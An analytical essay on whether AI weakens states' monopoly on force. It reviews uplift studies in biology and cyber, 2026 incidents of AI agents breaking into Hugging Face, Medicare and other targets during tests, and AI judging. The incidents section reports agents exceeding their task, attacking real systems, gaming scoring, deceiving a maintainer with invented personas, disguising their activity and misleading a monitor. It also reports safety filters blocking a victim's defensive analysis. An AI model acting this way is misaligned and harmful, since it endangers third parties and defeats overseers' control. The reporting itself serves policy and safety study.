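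After Somalia's central government collapsed in 1991, people still settled many disputes under customary law, but it did not stop clan militias from fighting over the capital. Somaliland, in the north, has since built a government with its own police and courts, which operate alongside elders who apply customary law. Much of the elders' work now looks more like judging delegated by the state than a replacement for the state.

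One part of this system, shared liability, might suit AI better than outlawry does. If a group of owners had to pay for damage done by any member's AI agents, each owner would have a reason to check what the others were running. This could work even if software doesn't fear punishment, but only if someone could make the group pay.

### Merchants, reputation and the disputed law merchant

In the standard story of the "law merchant", medieval traders developed their own commercial law across Europe and enforced it without help from rulers. A merchant who ignored a ruling by his fellow traders lost his reputation, and they refused to deal with him. The economist Bruce Benson, a leading proponent of the story, argues more generally that where people cannot turn to the state, they need a credible threat of private sanctions instead.

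That threat works when a merchant's reputation is worth more to him than what he could steal. Suppose he could steal 100 coins from a partner, but his good reputation earns him 20 coins a year. If we ignore interest, he gains more by staying honest if he expects to trade for more than five years. He gains more by cheating if he is about to retire, if nobody will hear about the theft, or if he can start again under another name.

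Legal historians have challenged the claim that merchants settled their disputes without rulers. Stephen Sachs studied the records of the fair court at St Ives, in eastern England, which writers often cite as an example of merchant justice. The court belonged to the abbot of Ramsey, who held the fair under a royal grant, and its officers could seize a debtor's goods. Emily Kadens finds little evidence for a single customary law that merchants shared across Europe. She thinks many customs were local, and that widely shared rules came in large part from contracts and legislation. If Sachs and Kadens are right, much merchant justice relied on force delegated by rulers, which makes it closer to modern arbitration than to a court without a state.

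The Hanseatic League, an association of trading cities in northern Europe, relied more on reputation. According to Abramson, its harshest penalty for a city that refused to contribute money was expulsion. It could not compel all its members to take part when it went to war with Denmark in 1360. But its members were cities with their own governments, so ordinary public force within those cities backed the league's reputational sanctions.

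Quaker merchants in Pennsylvania relied mainly on reputation among themselves, though they lived under a state that could punish violence. Constantin says that they lent to one another at little or no interest and charged fixed prices, which customers liked. Membership was therefore worth money, which gave Quakers a financial reason to keep to the rules. The example suggests that judging disputes privately works best where membership brings benefits that are hard to get elsewhere.

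### Names, repeated dealing and equal strength

Each of these systems worked only if people could tell who its members were. Constantin points out that cheats can copy a badge such as a style of dress, so she prefers to define a community as everyone no court has declared an outlaw. That definition works when a person has one body and a name his neighbours know, but an AI agent's owner could delete it if it had a bad record and start a copy under a new name. In terms of the merchant's calculation, the agent would have no future earnings to lose.

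Requiring a deposit or tying every agent to an identifiable owner could solve part of the problem, and some new dispute services for software agents use such methods. If an agent that can steal 100 coins must first deposit 100, it gains nothing by stealing them. But a deposit does not cover greater harm, and the parties have to trust whoever holds it.

The need for repeated dealing is less of an obstacle. Munger argued that the state's monopoly made more sense when it was hard to keep track of reputations. AI agents could check a stranger's record in seconds, so reputation might work among millions of people who never meet twice, which was impossible at medieval fairs. But the records would have to be accurate, and AI also makes it easy to fabricate praise and accusations.

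Rough equality of strength is harder to provide. Outlawry works only if the neighbours can overpower the outlaw, and exclusion from trade works only on someone who needs to trade. In thirteenth-century Iceland, the strongest families could ignore a judgment that would have ruined an ordinary farmer. A company with AI far ahead of everyone else's could ignore judgments too, and its customers might depend on it too much to stop dealing with it.

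## Tests of how far AI helps individuals and small groups to do harm

Islamic State and the Colombian armed groups adopted a weapon that anyone could buy, but biological weapons and attacks on company networks have so far required skills that few people have. Researchers can test whether AI supplies those skills by comparing people given AI with people given only the internet, or by letting a model attack a practice network.

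### Novices in a biology laboratory

In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94 per cent of virology experts on practical questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether untrained people could turn such answers into laboratory work. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.) For eight weeks that summer, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

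An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of the 153 participants to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without their usual filters for dangerous requests, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), against five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). With so few successes, chance could easily explain the difference. The AI group did better at four of the five tasks taken separately, most clearly at growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded against 55.3 per cent. Even that gap fell just short of statistical significance.

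Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in a statistical model after the trial. They estimate that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This means AI could have had no effect or even reduced the chance of success. A threefold gain from those AI models looks unlikely, though an analysis added afterwards is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

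The planned comparison could have missed a large effect. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish, but far fewer in both groups did. At the completion rate they saw, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because video shows manual technique better than text does. People who used AI found it less helpful in the last week than in the second, while people without it grew more confident that it would have helped them. The people who used AI most did no better at growing cells than those who used it least.

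### Bad hands or bad advice

Developers have since replaced the models in the trial. Better models would change the result little if the novices failed because they lacked hands-on skill, but a lot if they failed because the models gave them bad advice.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), researchers at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, went back to the AI group's conversations and notebooks for *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They looked closely at a step that needs only a computer, in which participants chose components from a supplied set. The original analysis counted 56 people as choosing correctly, because the right components were among those they requested. The notebooks showed that many of them then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people began the manual work with components and a method that could have succeeded. Of these, 12 succeeded,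 which is 41 per cent of the 29 but 21 per cent of the original 56.

The higher figure may overstate the novices' manual skill, since those who chose well may also have been more careful at the bench. But it suggests that poor advice caused some failures that had looked like clumsiness. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. That is a good reason to expect a larger effect from a new trial, but there seems to be no published laboratory trial of novices using these models.

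*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger gain from mid-2025 models when novices worked only at a computer. The study gave novices eight sets of difficult biology problems. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets with expert scores, novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet.

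The comparison with experts favours the novices, who had ample time, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes a question. The groups were also small. Ten people did the written problems and 47 did the programming ones. Still, almost 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information from the models, despite their safeguards. The models alone often outscored the novices using them, so people with more practice at questioning AI might gain more.

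The two studies used models of similar generations, so differences between models probably don't explain most of the gap between a fourfold gain on paper and a doubtful one in the laboratory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, draws the same contrast and cites a finding that current models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. Accurate guidance removes one of the obstacles that Rodriguez and colleagues identified, but someone still has to do the laboratory work.

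Forecasters expected the risk of an attack to rise less steeply than skill. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they judged that an outbreak caused by people would be twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold gain in skill. This estimate deserves some caution, because forecasters had also expected 27 per cent of the AI group to finish the core tasks.

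### Attacks on simulated networks

Testers can let a model carry out a whole cyberattack by itself because the attack requires no physical work. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network with about 20 machines. An intruder who already has a foothold must complete 32 steps to take over the network. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours.

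AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published a month later, reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed all the steps in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in three.

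The rise from three completions in ten attempts to six is weak evidence that the newer version was better, because a model that succeeds 45 per cent of the time would quite often finish three times in one set of ten and six times in another. A second simulated network provides stronger evidence. No model had ever completed it before the newer version did so in three of ten attempts.

AISI also tests models on shorter cyber tasks and tracks how long a task they can complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by the time an expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. They solved nearly all of the longest tasks, so the test can no longer measure the limits of their ability.

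The simulated networks were easier targets than many real ones because they had no active defenders or tools for stopping intruders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once somebody has got it inside, but that the tests cannot show whether it could attack well-defended ones.

AISI did not compare people who had the model with people who didn't, so these results do not strictly measure uplift. But when a model performs every step after the break-in, its user needs much less skill than a novice needs at a laboratory bench. The user has to choose a target, gain access to it and pay for the computing. In these tests the model followed instructions to attack, unlike the AI agents in several 2026 incidents.

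### The developers' danger thresholds

OpenAI makes a stronger claim about its own GPT-6 Astra than AISI made about Mythos Preview. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, a model rated High needs safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development.

OpenAI rates a model Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many important, well-protected real-world systems and build working attacks on them. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. In August 2026 the company could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. On 1 September it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model to do so. It had rated GPT-5.6 Sol and other earlier models no higher than High.

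If OpenAI's rating of Astra is right, AISI's main reservation about Mythos Preview does not apply to Astra, because the rating's definition covers well-protected systems. OpenAI was judging its own product, and a reputation for power can help to sell it. But Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned that the new safeguards accompanying the rating may wrongly flag legitimate work and slow or stop it, including work unrelated to security. A company that only wanted publicity would have little reason to inconvenience its customers like this.

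Developers' findings on biology are harder to interpret. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic ran its own trials with novices, found notable gains in planning how to acquire a biological weapon, and put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards partly for that reason. In its June 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5's safety tests, known as a system card, Anthropic wrote that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". But it judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

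The threshold concerns well-resourced groups, which can already hire biologists and buy equipment, so it applies more to organisations like Aum Shinrikyo than to a student working alone. It also concerns novel weapons, so a model that falls short of it might still help someone make a known one.

### How soon the capability becomes private

People who run an open-weight model privately can remove its safeguards. Therefore, when a closed model gains a dangerous capability, defenders have only until open-weight models catch up to prepare for unrestricted use of that capability.

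AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) rated GLM-5.2 the best open-weight model at cyber tasks. On short tasks it matched Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model Anthropic had released four months before GLM-5.2. On the simulated networks it matched only Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before GLM-5.2. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of four months on its index of general capability. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported a longer lag for cyber capability alone, with GLM-5.3 as the leading open model.

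| Source of estimate | Capability | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6–10 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 months |

AISI thinks the cyber gap narrowed after 2025. Epoch's later figure doesn't show that it has widened again, because the two organisations use different tests. If open-weight models remained four to seven months behind, one would match the first version of Mythos Preview between August and November 2026, and Astra between January and April 2027.

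AISI warns that its figures do not predict whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview made. One early sign suggested they might need longer. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model about to become open-weight, performed significantly below the latest leading models. It was still better than GLM-5.2, The Decoder reports, and it helped with attacks without refusing.

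Running a model privately also requires hardware. A model with 700 billion parameters, each taking up one byte, needs about 700 gigabytes of memory to run at a useful speed, while a good home graphics card has 24 or 32. A user would have to buy or rent a server with several specialised processors. Most individuals could not afford to buy one, though a criminal gang could. Renting by the hour costs much less but leaves a record with the company that owns the machines.

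Price is hardly an obstacle for people who run models on somebody else's computers. At the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt at AISI's 32-step network attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro was also less capable, and did worse on that network than a closed model seven months older.

### What defenders gain from the same models

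People who maintain software can use these models to find its flaws before attackers do. AISI notes that defenders have reported significant advances in finding flaws by using recent models, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has published advice on how to use the models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, has testified that AI can do a great deal for cyber defence. The evidence on offence is much better, because none of these sources provides a measurement of defence comparable to AISI's counts of completed attacks.

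The Forum also testified that today's cyber capabilities follow a long-standing trend and are not an unexpected jump. Figures from AISI, which does not sell models, are evidence against this, at least for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

The lag between closed and open-weight AI models gives defenders a head start, but in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of software flaws, it doesn't remove the problem. If maintainers use a closed AI model to find and fix half of a system's flaws, an attacker who later searches at random with an equally capable open-weight model can still expect half of the flaws he finds to be unfixed.

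Maintainers can use the head start only if they get early access to the best model and their users install the fixes in time. Restricting Astra's cyber functions keeps them from attackers, but also makes early access harder to get for defenders OpenAI has not approved.

### From passing a test to defying a state

None of these tests included anyone trying to catch the attacker, so they do not show whether he could expect to go unpunished. Hong and colleagues gave their participants a fully equipped laboratory with the materials in stock, and did not ask them to combine the tasks into one project. An attacker would have to obtain the laboratory and materials without alerting a supplier or a neighbour, and would then need a virus that spread after he released it.

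Someone who completed the 32 steps in AISI's test against a real company would control the network of one small business. This would be a serious crime, but like a bank robbery, it would not end the state's monopoly on legitimate force. Police could still look for the attacker through the computers they rented, the way they first got in, and any money they tried to collect.

The state's monopoly on force would be under more threat if one person with a capable private model could attempt thousands of computer break-ins, too many for the police to trace. Some victims would then have no realistic prospect of seeing anyone punished, even in a country with well-policed streets. AISI's prices suggest that one person could afford the computing, although the open-weight models it priced did not finish the attack.

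In biology, by contrast, one success might be enough, as in Bostrom's example of the engineered germ, so even a small gain among novices could matter if very many people tried. But the participants in Hong's trial were paid volunteers, so their completion rate doesn't measure how many people would want to try.

AISI plans to add active monitoring and real-time responses to its simulated networks. Tests on those networks should show whether a model can finish an attack before defenders stop it, but not whether the police could later find the person who started it.

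## Incidents in which AI agents acted without authority

In 2026, AI agents broke into organisations that nobody had told them to attack. Their operators were testing what the models could do, often in cybersecurity, and had switched off some of the safeguards that protect the public. In every case, we know who started the agents, but no person intended the break-in.

### The attack on Hugging Face

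Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and data. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing ran their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took passwords and other credentials, and downloaded four private collections of code, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. An internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent was mainly responsible. Some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

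OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

The test asked each agent to break into software and retrieve a secret text called a flag. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. The agents soon worked out how to produce flags without solving the tasks, but their messages show that they expected the scoring software to check their method as well as the flag. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident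 and the road ahead* (2026), the company's version of the test did not check the method, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

A few agents refused to take part, and one described the activity in its reasoning as "clearly unethical". Another stopped because the target was outside its task, then continued when a fellow agent posted "GO". More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board during the main phase of the attack joined in. Soldiers' refusals restrain a ruler only if enough soldiers refuse, and too few agents refused in this case.

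Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own AI-assisted monitoring, removed the agents and rebuilt the affected machines. When it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it had reported the attack to law enforcement but did not know who was responsible. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July OpenAI received an alert about its internal systems, and on 20 July it discovered that its own agents were probably involved. It then shut down the tests and told Hugging Face, and it informed the public on 21 July.

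OpenAI could have acted much sooner. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, an alert led staff to link suspicious activity to the same cybersecurity test, but the staff on call advised that nobody needed to stop it. A week later, the agents overloaded an internal service until it failed. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July. The company says that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

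### The organisations breached by Anthropic's models

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its Claude models had broken into three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environments.

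Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 systems installed it within about an hour. The model used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. An unreleased research model broke into a third organisation's web application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

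The software library's automatic security system removed the package. Neither of the first two victims Anthropic reached had noticed the attacks. Anthropic halted its cyber tests on 23 July and sent notices to all three organisations on 27 July. Its report does not mention notifying any government, so officials may have learned of the breaches when the public did, on 30 July.

In a September follow-up, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. It also reported that Opus 4.7 had deleted some of its victim's records. A wider search of about 481 million records found no other case as severe.

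Anthropic also revised its explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, whose reasoning stated that they were in a simulation. But when researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in its record with clearer signs that the systems were real, it usually continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and pursued their task recklessly. Even the research model may have stopped by luck, since it kept attacking in most reruns.

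In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Disconnecting the tests from the internet would have prevented all four incidents, but it would not have removed the models' tendency to continue.

### AISI's tests on the live internet and in simulation

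The British government had a similar incident in its own laboratory. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge, using seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters against misuse, as was standard in its cyber tests. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. This happened in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (about 21 per cent) and one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (about 3 per cent).

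In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used their accounts to press the project's maintainer, who approves changes, to accept the code. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to make that activity look harmless. It also sent people messages and files meant to get them or their AI coding tools to run malicious code.

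AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and ended every run within an hour. AISI is a government body, so part of the state knew as soon as the team noticed. AISI has found no resulting harm. GitHub, the website that hosts the software project, helped to remove what the agents had left behind and confirmed that they had broken its terms of service. AISI's published summary mentions no legal action. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second testing organisation disclosed further cases on the same day.

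In some runs, errors in AISI's instructions had made the task look impossible to complete within its intended limits. This can't fully explain the behaviour, because the agent also exceeded those limits in some runs where it had everything it needed. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, and it isn't sure when the agents recognised that the people were real.

AISI later ran another test, in which everything was simulated, so nobody was at risk. The Next Web reported in September that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra carried out a supply-chain attack, which corrupts software that other people will install, in 29.2 per cent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent. Nobody had asked for the attack, and its targets were outside the assigned task. AISI had again turned off OpenAI's cyber filters.

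These percentages do not predict how often the public version of Astra would attack someone, since its users would face those filters. They also count completed attacks, so some of the increase could come from Astra, the more capable model, being better at finishing attacks rather than more willing to start them. But the result makes it harder to dismiss the summer's incidents as a fault that newer models no longer have.

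### The Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June, an unreleased model that OpenAI was testing got into a website of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and accessed non-public statistics. OpenAI says the model was looking for answers and accessed no personal health records. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's agents also reached data on other Australian government websites, at least five in all.

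Nobody seems to have noticed or stopped the model at the time. OpenAI discovered the breach in August while reviewing old records after the Hugging Face attack. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the government on 10 September by emailing a publicly available address. That was 12 weeks after the breach. The news took another nine days to reach the prime minister's office, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents released in November.

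Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public later in September and criticised OpenAI's response, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later agreed that the breach might never have become known without the company's email.

### How governments responded

Kwon made that admission on 6 October in Sydney, at a hearing of the Australian parliament's inquiry into AI. He began with an apology and said OpenAI should have told the people affected much sooner, even with incomplete information. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined to appear. The committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the Medicare incident "utterly unacceptable".

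The Australian government set up a taskforce and began reviewing the breach and the security of its own computer systems. In October it was still considering whether OpenAI had broken Australian law. It was also considering whether to require reporting of cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and OpenAI told the committee it would welcome such a requirement. By late November the government was considering AI safety legislation for 2027.

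US Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach in September. An official at the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Axios reported that this investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack.

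Cases like these would be hard to prosecute because hacking offences usually require a person who meant to gain access without permission. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that it was unclear whether his company would withdraw its report to law enforcement. A victim might find it easier to sue for negligence, which requires carelessness rather than intent, but would normally have to prove a loss. OpenAI's August account of the incident mentions neither charges nor a lawsuit.

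### The case for calling them company accidents

These incidents can be read as industrial accidents, which existing law already covers. A factory owner is liable for a chemical leak even if he didn't intend it, and the operators here are also identifiable companies with assets. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the attacker in the Hugging Face incident used known methods, though its speed and autonomy were new, and that the main lessons are old ones, such as isolating untrusted code and limiting what stolen credentials can do.

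The agents also fell well short of the independent software that Veitch describes. They ran on other people's computers, and the operators could shut the agents down once they understood what was happening. None of the agents had a secure income. Mythos 5 looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number but got none. Under the impunity test, the agents' actions were harm without permission but not rival force, because nothing suggests that a court order to switch off the machines would have failed.

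The incidents provide little evidence on the other two tests. No private body imposed a judgment that a state court would have refused to enforce. GitHub's rules came closest, but GitHub was cooperating with a government institute. As for whom people think they ought to obey, OpenAI sent a senior executive to apologise to a parliament and supported new duties to report. This is some evidence that OpenAI accepts the state's authority, although it also wanted to repair its reputation.

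This reading is weaker if it depends on the accidents being easy to prevent. OpenAI found that its agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems in the same test when they had the instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT, but operators have to remember to use such protections. Anthropic found that one of its newer monitors, which checks a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model's claim to be in a simulation misled the monitor too.

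### The case that states already depend on private firms

The other reading starts from how the incidents were discovered. The only one that a public authority detected first was AISI's, and AISI, itself a public authority, was running the agents.

| Incident | When the agents acted | When their operator found out | When the target found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | By 16 July, on its own |
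| Anthropic's first three | From April | 24 July | From 27 July, after Anthropic's notices |
| Anthropic's fourth | January | August | By September, from Anthropic |
| AISI's software project | 25–28 July | 28 July | When the maintainer reviewed the code |
| Medicare | 18 June | August | 10 September, from OpenAI |

Companies also hold most of the evidence. By October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about security incidents involving its agents. It was spending over $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of records. To repeat that search, a police force would need the company's data and probably its computers.

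Outside investigators have needed the companies' consent. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, but OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. They said that, apart from the removals noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Anthropic has since given METR wider access for at least eight weeks. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the findings.

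Hugging Face also found that it depended on AI companies for its defence. When it tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, their safety filters blocked the work because the filters could not distinguish a victim from an attacker. The company instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own machines. This lends some support to Buterin's preference for spreading defensive tools, though an attacker could obtain the same model just as easily.

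A state can depend on others in this way and still keep its monopoly. Police have long relied on victims to report burglaries and on banks to keep records of payments. If the law required companies to keep logs and report incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic would be doing much of what they did voluntarily under the state's authority. But the state would find that duty hard to enforce if it could not discover breaches that companies did not disclose. The strongest evidence in these cases that the monopoly is eroding is that OpenAI could probably have said nothing about the Medicare incident and gone unpunished.

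The incidents do not show whether governments now miss a larger share of attacks than before. Kwon described the breach as "not super-sophisticated", and human hackers have long broken into poorly defended government websites undetected. The operators were unusually easy to hold responsible because they kept detailed records and had reputations to protect. Someone who runs an open-weight model on a rented server may keep no records and would have little reason to notify the victim.

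## Experiments and services in which AI settles disputes

The incidents of 2026 are mainly evidence about whether states can still find and punish people who use force without permission. States also claim the final authority to settle disputes. Hammond predicts that businesses will leave overloaded courts for AI arbitrators, which assumes that AI can judge disputes competently and that people will accept its rulings. The state's claim would weaken only if losers also complied without a court to enforce the ruling.

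### AI judges that follow the letter of the law

In 2016 the legal scholars Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn published an experiment in which 31 US federal judges decided a simulated appeal, adapted from a real war crimes case. The case files varied in whether they portrayed the defendant sympathetically and, separately, in whether the lower court had followed precedent. The judges responded to the portrayal and ignored the precedent, whereas a judge who simply applied the law would have done the opposite. Law students who decided the same case followed precedent.

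In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the case to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Like the students, it was strongly influenced by precedent but not by sympathy. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (Posner and Saran, 2025), a summary that they had Anthropic's Claude write and then lightly edited, describes their attempts to make GPT-4o behave more like a judge. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and they explicitly told it to consider sympathy. It acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

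The comparison includes only 31 human judges. They were split among four versions of the file, so about eight read each version, and any test of the effect of precedent compares about 15 judges with about 16. A test with groups that small could easily miss even a difference of 30 percentage points, so precedent may have mattered more to the judges than the result suggests. The effect of sympathy is better supported because it was large enough to detect, though small studies tend to exaggerate the effects they find.

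Posner and Saran's later paper, *Silicon Formalism*, compared GPT-5 with 61 federal judges on the question of which state's law applies to a car accident. In the case, as Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* describes it, a driver gives a friend a lift, has an accident and injures the friend. The versions differed in where the accident happened, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the court had to apply a rigid rule or a looser standard. GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time. The judges were inconsistent and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, according to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's account of a lecture Posner gave in April 2026. The experiment defines an error as a departure from the law, but Posner and Saran acknowledge that a judge who departs from a surface reading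 of a loose standard may be using the discretion that the standard allows.

Posner does not think these results favour AI judges, because GPT-4o resembled the students, and experienced judges are presumably better at the job than students. "Would you want law students to be judges?" he asked his audience. He also argues that AI models learn the "official story" of the law from published opinions, which justify decisions without revealing what led the judges to them. The reasons a model gives may not explain its decision either.

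People who worry about arbitrary power might still prefer the student. If two men did the same thing, it seems wrong for one to go free because his life story is more touching, and one argument for state courts was that people can predict their rulings. Posner and Saran doubt that there are many cases where strict rule-following is desirable and emotion might cloud a judge's view. Commercial contract disputes are probably the best place to look for them, since both sides agreed to the rules in advance and mostly want predictable rulings.

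A model that is consistent on questions with clear answers may still be inconsistent on vague words. Purushothama, Waldon and Schneider (2025), in *Not ready for the bench*, found that language models' interpretations of legal texts were unstable and did not match people's. Judges already consult models on such questions. One US appeals judge asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, though the answer did not decide the case. Curl, Henderson and colleagues (2025), in *Judges Shouldn't Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text*, object that private interests shape the models. A court that relied on a company's model for the meaning of words would give that company some influence over the law, a mild version of the dependence Cotra fears for police and soldiers.

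### Whether people accept an AI's ruling

In two experiments for *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia found that ordinary people thought proceedings before a human judge were fairer than similar proceedings before an AI judge. The gap shrank when the AI judge gave the parties a hearing and when its decisions were easier to interpret. People worried mostly about whether an AI judge would reach the right result and consider the case thoroughly, and less about whether it would treat them with dignity. Doubts about accuracy and thoroughness could fade if AI judges built up a good record.

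The American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026) reports that arbitration professionals who regularly use AI trust it significantly more than those who do not. The association is a non-profit that runs arbitrations and offers AI services, and its partner in the study, Jus Mundi, sells legal software, so both have an interest in the result. The title implies that experience produces trust, but people who trusted AI to begin with were probably more likely to start using it.

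These studies measure opinions, and people may feel differently once an AI's ruling has cost them money. A better measure of legitimacy would be whether people who lose before an AI pay without being chased as often as people who lose before a human arbitrator. Nobody seems to have published that comparison. In very close cases, Posner would prefer "a human to flip the coin" over even an accurate AI judge, because people could then argue about the result.

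### Simulated agents that accept a sovereign

In *Artificial Leviathan* (2024), Dai and colleagues tested whether AI agents left to themselves would set up an authority. They used a language model to run a small group of agents with human-like drives and a need for food. The agents could farm, trade or rob one another, and an agent that lost a fight could submit to the winner in return for protection. At first they robbed one another freely, but more of them submitted over time, until all the others obeyed a single agent and the group mostly lived in peace.

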